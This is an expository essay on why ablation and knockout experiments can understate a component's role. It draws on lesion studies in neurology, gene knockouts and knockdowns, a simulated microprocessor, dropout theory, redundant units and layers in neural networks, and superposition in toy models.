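Friston and Price illustrate their argument with three patients. One had damage to the left putamen, left insula and left parietal cortex, and had trouble reading. The other two each had damage to only one of these regions and could read. Friston and Price infer that there are two pathways for reading, one through the parietal cortex and one through the putamen and insula, and that either is enough. This fits a study of healthy readers, in which people with more activity in the putamen tended to have less in the parietal cortex. The evidence from the patients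 is suggestive, but there are only three of them, and the one who had trouble reading had more damaged regions, so he or she may have lost something else that reading requires. A patient with equally extensive damage that spared one of the two pathways would be a useful comparison.

People's brains also differ in how they perform the same task. Price shows scans of two patients with damage to the left angular gyrus, a region that neurologists have associated with reading since the 1890s. The patient with the slightly larger lesion reads without difficulty, while the other has difficulty reading and writing. *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience* reports that native speakers of Chinese and of English had markedly different brain activity during simple arithmetic, though they performed equally well.

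Noppeney, Friston and Price distinguish two possibilities in *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004). A single brain may contain several systems that can do the same task, some of which may be idle while another works. Alternatively, each person may have only one such system, but which one may vary between people. In that case, a given area might be necessary for the task in some people but not others, and a study that pooled their results would find no necessary area even though each person has one.

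### Silent knockouts

A knockout is an organism in which geneticists have removed or disabled a gene. Surprisingly many knockouts seem healthy. *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation* (Amini, Holstege and Kemmeren, 2017) reports that over 66% of baker's yeast strains with one deleted gene show little or no effect on growth in a single rich medium. Growth is a crude measure, so the paper also covers how each deletion affected the activity of all the other genes. Of 1,484 deletions, 784 (53%) changed the activity of no more than three.

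One reason a gene knockout may have little effect is that another gene compensates for the missing one, and double knockouts sometimes confirm this. Mice can live without Cdk2, the gene for an enzyme that helps drive cell division, or without the related gene Cdk4, but embryos that lack both die before birth. The two genes overlap only partly in function, since mice without Cdk2 are infertile, while mice without Cdk4 are small and develop diabetes.

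In fruit flies, the genes roX1 and roX2 produce RNA molecules that help males double the output of their single X chromosome. Males can do without either gene, but *Reverse-genetics studies of lncRNAs* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2020) lists a loss of viability in males that lack both. The two RNA molecules differ greatly in length and share little of their sequence, so they are degenerate, and a search for a close copy of either one could easily have missed the other.

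Amini and colleagues estimated how many of the 784 silent deletions redundancy could explain. They reasoned that a gene with a complete substitute should be silent under all conditions, so they used data on how the yeast strains grew under many conditions to look for pairs of silent genes whose deletion rarely did any harm. Pairs descended from the same ancestral gene accounted for 133 of the silent genes (17%), and pairs in alternative pathways for 97 (12%). They attributed the remaining 554 (71%) to growth conditions, because the cell does not need the gene in the medium tested but would need it elsewhere. For example, genes for meiosis, the kind of cell division that precedes sexual reproduction, contribute little while yeast is simply growing.

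The 71% is what remained after Amini and colleagues counted the redundant genes, and it is probably too high. They set strict criteria for redundancy to keep false positives down to about 10%, so they must have missed some redundant pairs. They also counted only complete substitutes. If two degenerate genes cover for each other in the rich medium but not in salty water, both would fall within the 71%. Still, a silent knockout is poor evidence for redundancy until somebody has tried other conditions.

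Knocking out a gene in mice can also have no apparent effect until the animals are under strain. Gao and colleagues recount that several groups knocked out a gene called Malat1 and saw no apparent effect. Other groups found effects when they put such mice under strain. One found larger areas of dead brain tissue and worse neurological scores. Another gave a high-fat diet to mice prone to artery disease, and those without Malat1 developed larger deposits in their arteries.

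*Mechanotransduction and cell fate* (Estrada Elorza, Cruz-Lemini and colleagues, 2026) reviews a group of proteins that let cells sense mechanical force. Mice without one of these proteins, TRPA1, have normal skeletons even though cartilage cells produce it. Researchers often explain such results by redundancy, but they have seldom removed the protein together with its supposed substitutes. The review argues that without that experiment, redundancy is "an inference from a negative result rather than a positive finding".

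Estrada Elorza and colleagues suggest that some of these proteins matter only when tissue has to repair itself. Studies of the related protein TRPV4 give this some support, because mice without it develop almost normally but their cartilage degenerates with age. TRPA1's role in repair is still a prediction. After researchers induced arthritis, the cartilage of mice without TRPA1 fared no worse than that of other mice. The objection to redundancy therefore applies here too, because a need that appears only in some untested situation is also inferred from a negative result.

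A knockout that causes damage can also mislead us. Mice that inherited a deletion of the gene H19 from their mothers grew too large, which suggested that H19 restrains growth. But the deletion had also removed DNA that controls the neighbouring gene Igf2, and researchers attributed the overgrowth to increased Igf2 activity. Gao and colleagues also list a later experiment in which knockout mice that produced extra H19 RNA weighed less. H19 may therefore restrain growth after all, but the evidence for this came from restoring the RNA, since the deletion alone could not provide it.

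### When knockouts and knockdowns disagree

Geneticists can also reduce a gene's activity temporarily, which they call a knockdown. They usually introduce a short piece of RNA that makes the cell destroy the gene's messenger RNA instead of turning it into protein. Knocking down a gene often has different effects from knocking it out. *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia* (Guidi, Velayos‐Baeza and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that the effects differ in around 80% of cases in zebrafish.

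The difference may be due to compensation. An animal that has lacked a gene since conception can develop differently and make more use of other genes, while a sudden loss gives it little time to adjust. If so, the knockdown is the better guide to what the gene does in a normal animal. Rathour and Narayanan (2019), in *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity*, warn that a deficit after a knockout may come from the body's adjustment to the loss rather than the loss itself. They also argue that a deficit does not rule out degeneracy. Even if two structures can both perform a function in a normal animal, one may not make up for the loss of the other on the measure a researcher chose.

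Guidi and colleagues examine a case in which the knockdowns were probably wrong. In rats, knocking down any of three genes linked to dyslexia kept many young neurons from reaching their proper places in the developing cortex. Mice with the same genes knocked out had a normally layered cortex. Compensation seemed a natural explanation, and researchers tested it in two ways:

- They bred mice that lacked both Kiaa0319, one of the three genes, and its closest relative. The cortex was still normal.
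- They disabled Kiaa0319 or Dcdc2, another of the three, only in young neurons and at the stage when the rat experiments had taken place. This left the animals little chance to compensate, but the neurons migrated normally.

Other researchers then tried a knockdown of Dcx, a gene related to Dcdc2, in mice that had no Dcx. The RNA disrupted the migration of neurons just as much as in ordinary mice, even though its target was missing. Guidi and colleagues conclude that such side effects are a likely reason for the original results, though rats and mice may also differ, and a knockdown reduces the protein faster than disabling the gene does.

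Ablating part of a trained neural network is more like a gene knockdown than a knockout, because the network has no chance to relearn, although later components may still react to the change. Ablation can also have side effects. For example, zeroing a neuron that has a constant output can disrupt later layers that have adjusted to that output.

### Why exact duplicates should decay

Evolution gives a reason to doubt that exact duplicates are common. If two genes do the same job equally well, a mutation that disables one does no harm, so natural selection does not remove it. Eventually one of the genes stops working, and selection then preserves only the other. Amini and colleagues note that most closely related pairs of yeast genes have diverged since duplication, though some can still compensate for each other's loss.

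In *Evolution of genetic redundancy* (1997), Martin Nowak and colleagues asked how redundant genes can be so widespread. Two equally good copies may both last a long time because chance takes a long time to eliminate one. Selection can also preserve both genes indefinitely if they differ in certain ways. One gene may do the job slightly better but suffer harmful mutations more often. Or one may do the job better, while the other has a second job that nothing else can do. Such genes are not exact duplicates, and the gene with a second job is a clear case of degeneracy.

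Identical copies can persist if each of them sometimes fails while the organism is developing. Let e be the probability that a copy fails and u the probability that a mutation disables it in a given generation. An organism with one copy lacks the function with probability e, and one with two copies lacks it with probability e², assuming that they fail independently. The second copy therefore improves the odds by

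e − e² ≈ e

and selection can maintain it, roughly speaking, if e is greater than u. Suppose that e is 1 in 10,000 and u is 1 in 1,000,000. The benefit of the spare copy is then about a hundred times the rate at which mutations destroy it. But if a geneticist knocks out one copy in 100 mice, the expected number of affected animals is only 0.01. The knockout will almost certainly look silent, even though the gene matters enough for selection to preserve it.

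### The "Donkey Kong transistors"

Nobody knows what every part of a brain or a cell does, so inferences from damage can't be checked against a complete account. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up one of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall). They then damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of the game.

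| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

Damage to any one of 186 transistors stopped only one of the three games. If damage to one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and damage to another stops only Space Invaders, we have a double dissociation as clear as any in neurology, and we might call the first a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and no part of the chip is specific to any game. Damage to a transistor stops any game that relies on an operation the damage disrupts. Other games may rely on the same operation, so testing a fourth game could show that the label is wrong.

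About 45% of the transistors made no difference to any game, not far below the 53% of yeast deletions that barely affected other genes. But this kind of chip has little of the redundancy found in living things. Starting three games probably did not use everything the chip can do, or some transistors were already on whenever it mattered. Forcing a transistor on is also not quite the same as removing it, since a transistor that is stuck on can disturb the circuits around it. Some of the 1,560 transistors that stopped every game may have done so for this reason.

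Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from the experiment if they had made the processor repeat a single operation, such as the same piece of arithmetic at every step. Any damage would then have affected that operation rather than a whole game. They add that finding a behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

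## How training produces duplicated components

Dropout, a procedure that switches neurons off at random during training, was standard practice for about a decade. A neural network trained this way benefits from having spare neurons, because it has to work with some of its neurons missing. Similarly, identical copies of a gene can persist if each copy sometimes fails while the organism is developing, because a spare can then take over.

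### Dropout step by step

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. They attributed much of this to co-adaptation, where a neuron is useful only in combination with several particular others. Dropout makes such combinations unreliable because any of the others may be missing.

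For each training example, the procedure is:

1. Switch off each neuron in a layer with probability p, independently of the others. Hinton and colleagues switched off half.
2. Multiply the activations of the remaining neurons by 1/(1 − p), so that the layer's average output stays the same.
3. Calculate the network's error and adjust the weights using only the neurons that are still on.
4. Switch all the neurons back on and make a new random choice for the next example.

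After training, every neuron stays on. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) shrank the weights after training instead of scaling up the outputs of the neurons left on during training. The two methods have the same effect if the learning rate and starting weights are scaled to match. In one comparison on images of handwritten digits, a network with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) misclassified 1.62% of the test images. Adding dropout to the same network reduced this to 1.25%.

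Dropout in effect ablates random neurons at each training step, then adjusts the network to do better the next time. When a researcher later ablates a neuron, the network has already been trained to withstand that kind of damage.

### Why dropout favours copies

Suppose that a linear unit reads k identical copies of an input x, with weights w₁ to w_k, and that its output should be t. Let W be the sum of the weights. Without dropout, the unit outputs Wx. With dropout, each copy is multiplied by a random number mᵢ, which is 0 with probability p and 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The average of mᵢ is 1, and its variance is

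(1 − p) × 1/(1 − p)² − 1 = p/(1 − p)

The expected squared error is the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output:

E[(t − Σmᵢwᵢx)²] = (t − Wx)² + p/(1 − p) × x²Σwᵢ²

The first term depends only on the total weight W. The second is the penalty that dropout adds, and it depends on how the total is divided among the copies. We can rewrite the sum of squares as

Σwᵢ² = W²/k + Σ(wᵢ − W/k)²

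The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when every weight equals W/k. For a fixed total weight, the penalty is therefore least when the copies share the weight equally, and it is then

p/(1 − p) × x²W²/k

The following table gives the penalty for p = 0.5 when the input and the total weight are both 1.

| Number of copies | Penalty | Share of the signal lost with one copy |
|---|---|---|
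| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

Ablating one of ten copies would remove a tenth of the signal. With a hundred copies, the effect might well be too small to report.

Srivastava and colleagues derive the same penalty for linear regression even when the inputs are not identical. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) extends the idea to a broader class of models without hidden layers, though only as a first-order approximation. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, find a penalty of this form in deep networks that apply dropout to the last hidden layer. The formula is not very reliable beyond these cases. According to *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016), the penalty in a deep network can be negative, depends on the labels of the training examples, and often doesn't rise steadily with p.

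### Whether dropout creates the copies

The derivation assumes that the identical inputs already exist. For dropout to produce duplicates, it also has to make separate neurons learn the same thing. Zhang and Xu explain why it might, using a network with two neurons. Let o₁ and o₂ list what each neuron contributes to the output on every training example, and suppose that the two lists must add up to a target o*. We can write them as

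o₁ = s·o* + v

o₂ = (1 − s)·o* − v

where v is perpendicular to o*. The dropout penalty is proportional to the sum of their squared lengths:

‖o₁‖² + ‖o₂‖² = (s² + (1 − s)²)‖o*‖² + 2‖v‖²

The loss under dropout is smallest when v = 0 and s = ½, so that each neuron supplies half of the target on every example. Any other division gives the same output when both neurons are on.

Zhang and Xu tested this on a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, initialised so that ordinary training would barely change its random starting weights. With dropout, the neurons' input weights clustered around a few directions. In another experiment, the network had to imitate a single neuron, and with dropout its neurons' input weights pointed in only two directions. Training on very small batches of examples, which also adds noise, had no such effect. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, dropout also reduced the number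 of distinct directions needed to represent a layer's neurons.

Srivastava and colleagues considered whether a network might become robust to losing neurons by making many copies of each one, and called this "a poor solution". They compared it to repeating a message over a noisy line, which works but wastes capacity. Suppose a layer carries four numbers and must preserve them all if any one neuron is lost. Copying each number takes eight neurons. Five would be enough if the fifth carried the sum of the other four, because a missing number could be recovered by subtracting the remaining three from the sum. But the next layer would first have to detect which neuron was missing. A single weighted sum can't do that, so copying may be easier to learn even though it is wasteful.

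The copies don't have to be exact. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) analyses two neurons that learn the same feature from noisy data. Without dropout, the neurons train on the same examples and pick up similar errors. With dropout, each neuron misses some of the examples that the other sees, so their errors are more independent and partly cancel when the outputs are added. Mori and Mignacco also find that with very strong dropout, neurons in a network learning several features may never specialise. Each keeps responding equally to all of the features, so the layer consists of near-duplicates.

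Dropout can also make single neurons easier to understand. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks, each with 256 hidden neurons, to reconstruct images of digits. Neurons in the network trained with dropout responded to strokes, edges and spots, while no neuron in the other network seemed to detect anything meaningful by itself. This complicates interpretability because the training method that gave neurons recognisable functions also made it more likely that removing one would do little harm.

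### Current language models

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, released between 2018 and 2020, switched off 10% of activations, while the 2023 paper on Meta's LLaMA models doesn't mention dropout. Dropout declined because models now have so much training text that they rarely see the same passage twice. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that even the largest models typically go through their data only once. A model can hardly overfit to examples it never sees again, so it has less need for dropout. Many companies don't publish how they train their strongest models, so the evidence comes mainly from open ones.

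Liu and colleagues tested the practice by training BERT and two sizes of Pythia, another language model, with and without dropout. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. This fits Mori and Mignacco's theory, in which each example also appears only once and the best dropout rate is close to zero if the labels contain no noise.

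Liu and colleagues also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. The editing method MEND worked slightly better on models trained without dropout, while ReFT worked equally well on models trained with or without it. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. They did not look for the copies, so this is a hypothesis, and the ReFT result does not support it.

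GPT-2 small, the subject of much of the research on circuits, therefore comes from the period when dropout was normal. The pressure towards copies was weaker than in the table above, because the penalty at p = 0.1 is only a ninth of the penalty at p = 0.5. Even so, newer models may have fewer duplicates than GPT-2. They may still have some, since [later components can compensate for an ablation](#) in models trained without dropout, and copies can arise in several other ways.

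### Copies without dropout

A network with more neurons than it needs can contain several copies of the same neuron. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) studies "student" networks trained to imitate a smaller "teacher". In an idealised setting, a student that reproduces the teacher perfectly must contain at least one copy of every teacher neuron. Its surplus neurons may be further copies, in which case the output weights of all the copies of a teacher neuron add up to that neuron's output weight. They may also form groups whose outputs cancel, or produce a constant that other parts of the network offset.

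The student's error does not determine how the copies divide the output weight. Suppose the teacher's neuron has an output weight of 4 and the student has two copies of that neuron. The table shows the output weight left after we remove one copy.

| Weights of the two copies | Without the first | Without the second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 and −2 | −2 | 6 |

The three students produce the same output for every input, but an ablation experiment would give quite different results for them. In the first, one neuron seems to produce the whole behaviour. In the third, removing either copy impairs the output, and the second copy appears to work against the behaviour.

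Copies can also help a network that never loses any neurons. *Neural networks* (2023), a survey of the theory, explains that if a student network can train its output weights, several of its neurons can learn the same feature from noisy data and the network can average out their errors, so it becomes more accurate as it gets wider. If the output weights are fixed, the surplus neurons only add noise.

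Whether a feature ends up in one neuron or several can depend on the random initial weights. A ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight a contributes a·ReLU(w · x). Doubling a and halving w leaves this contribution the same but makes the input weights change direction faster, because the speed at which they do so is proportional to a/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A neuron with a = 2 and ‖w‖ = ½ therefore turns towards a useful feature 16 times as fast as one with a = ½ and ‖w‖ = 2, even though both initially contribute the same amount.

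*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows how large this difference can be. Eight neurons start with the same direction, and each makes an eighth of the total contribution. If they all have the same balance between input and output weights, they learn the feature together and still contribute an eighth each after training. If one has a much larger output weight relative to its input weights, and the other seven have the opposite imbalance, that neuron learns the feature alone. As it learns, it removes the error that would have driven the others to learn, and their contributions shrink to zero.

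Both networks end up computing the same function. Removing the important neuron from one destroys that function, while removing any neuron from the other removes an eighth of it. Wang proves the result for a simple network that learns a single feature, if the imbalance is large enough and the neurons start within 60 degrees of the feature. The case is artificial, but it shows that a neuron can be the only one performing a function because of how its weights were initialised, even though several neurons could have shared the task just as well.

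Residual connections, which let layers add to a running total like a transformer's residual stream, make whole layers easier to remove. In a network without them, each layer receives only the output of the one before:

output = f₂(f₁(x))

If we take out f₁, then f₂ receives x, which may look nothing like the inputs it was trained on. With residual connections, the same two layers give:

output = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

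Without f₁, this becomes x + f₂(x). We lose what f₁ added, and f₂ receives a somewhat different input, but x still reaches f₂ and the output. If f₁ makes only a small change to the total, f₂ may work almost as before. Successive layers can also each add part of the same result.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted single layers from VGG, an image classifier without residual connections, and its accuracy fell to chance. Deleting a single block from a 110-layer residual network usually made little difference.

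### Weight decay and limited capacity

We might expect weight decay to remove unnecessary copies, since it penalises the sum of the squares of all the weights. For ReLU neurons in a network with one hidden layer, it doesn't. Let q be a neuron's contribution, meaning its output weight multiplied by the length of its input weights. The cheapest way to achieve a given q is to make the two equal, which costs

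a² + ‖w‖² = 2|q|

Under weight decay, one neuron that contributes 4 therefore has a penalty of 8. Two copies that contribute 2 each have the same total penalty (4 + 4), while copies that contribute 6 and −2 have a total of 16 (12 + 4). Weight decay thus discourages copies that cancel each other, but its penalty doesn't depend on how many copies split the contribution. Dropout favours splitting it because its penalty depends on the squares of the contributions. One neuron contributing 4 has a penalty of 16, while two contributing 2 each have a total of 8 (4 + 4).

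Limited capacity does push against copies. Under dropout with p = 0.5, going from k copies to k + 1 reduces the penalty in the earlier example by

1/k − 1/(k + 1) = 1/(k(k + 1))

Suppose a neuron could reduce the error by 0.01 if it learned something else. A tenth copy of an existing neuron would reduce it by 0.011, so that copy is worth having, but an eleventh would reduce it by only 0.009. The more useful things there are to learn, the sooner copying stops being worthwhile. A network may also use the same neurons for several features, which makes it harder to say what counts as a copy.

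In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) varied the capacity of a layer directly by training versions of the image classifier ResNet50 whose last layer before the output had between 8 and 2,048 neurons. In the widest version, a small random selection of neurons could do some tasks almost as well as the whole layer. This redundancy gradually disappeared as the layer narrowed, and with eight neurons, more than 90% of the layer was needed to come close to its full performance.

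### How many neurons a network can lose

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) carried out one of the early systematic studies of ablation in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They set neurons or whole feature maps (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) to zero in random order in image classifiers of three sizes, and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

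Morcos and colleagues also measured how selective each unit was, meaning how much more it responded to one class of image than to the others. Selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage removing a unit would do. The correlation was 0.095 in the smallest network and −0.428 in a larger one, where the more selective units tended to matter less. Many highly selective units could be removed with hardly any effect, so the fact that a unit responds almost only to cats does not show that the network needs it. The units that could be removed may have had duplicates, or the network may not have used them.

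Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network that memorises its examples would make just enough copies to survive the dropout rate used in training. They tested this with rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on shuffled labels withstood ablation up to about the rate they had trained with, then quickly got worse. Networks trained on true labels continued to do well beyond that point and were about equally robust whichever rate they had trained with, so something other than dropout must account for much of their robustness.

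Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Frivolous Units*, asked what networks do with extra width. They distinguished two kinds of unit that a network could in principle do without:

- **Prunable units** can be removed without much change to the network's output.
- **Redundant units** have activations that can be calculated as a weighted sum of the activations of others in the same layer.

A redundant unit can't always be pruned on its own. The copies with weights of 6 and −2 are identical, but removing either changes the output unless we also adjust the weight of the one that remains. A unit that computes something unique can still be pruned if the rest of the network doesn't use its output.

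Casper and colleagues trained several image classifiers at a quarter, half, one, two and four times their usual width. To measure prunability, they estimated how many randomly chosen units they could ablate before more than 20% of the network's answers changed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86 on average, and the number of redundant units by 1.79 to 2.20. In nearly all of their experiments, the numbers of both kinds more than doubled. The number of other units also grew, but more slowly, so wider networks had a larger proportion of units they could do without.

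In AlexNet, an older image classifier, initialising with smaller random weights led to more prunable units as the network widened, while larger ones led to more redundant units. Dropout, weight decay and training on altered copies of the images had only modest effects, even when Casper and colleagues used all three together.

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi and colleagues reported similar redundancy in the language models BERT and XLNet, where at least 92% of the neurons could be removed when only a single task mattered. They kept the neurons most useful for each task, chosen from all the layers together, so this doesn't mean that any 8% would have been enough.

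Nanda and colleagues showed that a random subset of a layer's neurons can be almost as useful for a task as the whole layer. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and recorded the activations of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the output. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to sort images from another dataset, CIFAR10, into ten classes. A probe that read a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of one that read them all.

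The result depends on the task. The table shows what share of the neurons Nanda and colleagues could discard at random while keeping at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR10 (10 classes) | CIFAR100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
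| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Nine in ten of ResNet50's neurons could be removed when the task was telling pets apart, but only two in ten when it was telling flowers apart. A neuron may therefore be easy to replace for one task but not for another, just as a cell's genes can be easier to replace in some growing conditions than in others. When accuracy fell, the loss was concentrated in a few classes, so the average accuracy could hide serious damage to some of them.

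These results are weaker evidence for duplicates than they may seem. Nanda and colleagues trained a new probe for each selection of neurons, which shows that the selected neurons carry the information, but not that the original network, with its weights unchanged, would still work without the others. The neurons also don't have to be copies of one another. If a feature is distributed over 2,048 neurons, a few hundred may be enough to detect it even if each carries a different part of the pattern.

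Varying the dropout rate between 0.1 and 0.8 during ResNet50's training made almost no difference to this redundancy. Together with the findings of Morcos and Casper, this suggests that dropout is a minor cause of redundancy in wide image classifiers, even though there is a clear mathematical reason for it to favour copies. If the same is true of language models, training them without dropout will not have made single ablations much more reliable.

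### Removable layers

Whole layers of a language model can also be removed with little effect on some tests. Gromov and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), removed blocks of consecutive layers from several open models, then briefly retrained the models to repair the damage. Accuracy on question-answering tests hardly changed until a large share of the layers was gone, nearly half in some models, and then fell abruptly. The models' predictions of ordinary text worsened more gradually, so the removed layers had been doing something that the question-answering tests didn't measure. The retraining also let the models adjust to the removal, which an ordinary ablation doesn't.

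In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining the models, which kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deleting a layer near the beginning or end did the most harm, and deleting a middle layer did the least. Neighbouring layers can often change places, which suggests that they don't depend much on each other's results.

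A layer that we can remove may contribute little rather than have a duplicate. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models add much less to the residual stream, relative to what is already there, than layers in the first half. Skipping one of these later layers also has less effect on the layers after it and on the final prediction. This explains part of the earlier results without any duplication.

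Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict a deeper model's residual stream from a shallow model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up one model corresponded to a layer halfway up the other. If the extra layers had performed new kinds of computation, we would expect the later part of the deeper model to have no good match. The researchers conclude that the deeper model probably spreads the same computations over more layers. Each layer would then do a smaller part of a computation shared with neighbouring layers, and ablating it would reveal only that part.

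## Superposition: features that share neurons

A network that spreads a computation over several layers can keep working after losing one of them, even if no other layer duplicates it, and the same can happen with neurons within a single layer. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Each feature then depends on several neurons that also serve other features, so ablating one neuron slightly affects many features.

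### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

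h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W is wᵢ, the direction that stands for feature i. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps wᵢ · wⱼ. Before the network adds the bias b and applies the ReLU, its readout of feature i is therefore

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ(wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the second is interference. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by how important each feature is.

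A network with five features and two hidden numbers keeps more of the features when they are sparser. When the features are never zero, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five and arranges them as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU keeps only the two most important features at any sparsity.

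### Why sparsity makes overlap worthwhile

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with two features and one hidden number. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and is on with probability p, independently of the other. A network without superposition can store the first feature and always read the second as 0. It is wrong whenever the second is on, so its expected squared error is p. A network with superposition can store

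h = x₁ − x₂

and read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This works unless both are on. Then h is 0, the network reads both as off, and the squared error is 2. The expected error is 2p², which is smaller than p whenever p is below ½. If each feature is on 5% of the time, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

The pentagon packs features more tightly. Picture five arrows of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1, the five readouts are

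1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

when they should be 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The squared error is 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² ≈ 1.5. The ReLU turns the two negative readouts into zeros, which reduces the error to about 0.19. A network that kept two features and dropped three would make no error on the first two and an error of 1 on each of the others, or 0.6 on average. So the pentagon is the worse choice without a ReLU and the better one with it.

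A negative bias of b = −0.31 removes the remaining interference by bringing the neighbours' readouts to zero, but it also lowers the readout of feature 1 to 0.69. Longer arrows can make up for this when a feature is fully on, though weaker values still come out too small.

The pentagon fails when the wrong features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both on, their arrows add up to 0.62 times the arrow for feature 2, which lies between them. The hidden numbers are then exactly what they would be if feature 2 alone had a value of 0.62, and no method of reading them could tell the difference. How much this matters depends on how often several features are on at once:

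| Probability that each feature is on | None on | One on | Two or more on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| 10% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 0.1% |

Large networks have room for many more features. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its dimension. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small typically overlap by only about 1/√768, or 0.04.

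The toy model either drops a feature, stores it in superposition or gives it its own dimension, and small changes in sparsity or importance can switch the feature abruptly from one outcome to another. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) varied the number of features with 20 hidden dimensions and found that superposition came to dominate at lower sparsity when there were more features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which makes all features equally important, describes an intermediate stage in which features already overlap but the network still drops some of them.

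### Spread features and copied features

Suppose the pentagon's two hidden numbers are the activations of two neurons, and the arrow for feature 1 points along the axis of neuron 1. The table shows how each neuron responds when one feature is on, and how much of that feature's readout remains after we ablate either neuron.

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Left without neuron 1 | Left without neuron 2 |
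|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 35% | 65% |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 35% | 65% |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 90% | 10% |

Without neuron 2, the network loses 90% of features 2 and 5, but its output for inputs with feature 1 alone doesn't change. A researcher who tested only those inputs might wrongly conclude that the neuron is idle or has a duplicate. Ablation can also create a false signal. Feature 2 produces the activations 0.31 and 0.95, and setting the second to zero leaves the pattern that feature 1 would produce at a strength of 0.31.

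In a wider layer, each neuron matters less. Suppose a feature's direction has an entry of 0.1 or −0.1 for each of 100 neurons. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so when the feature has a value of 1, its readout is also 1. Setting one neuron to zero only lowers the readout to 0.99, so the network looks redundant even though no neuron has a duplicate.

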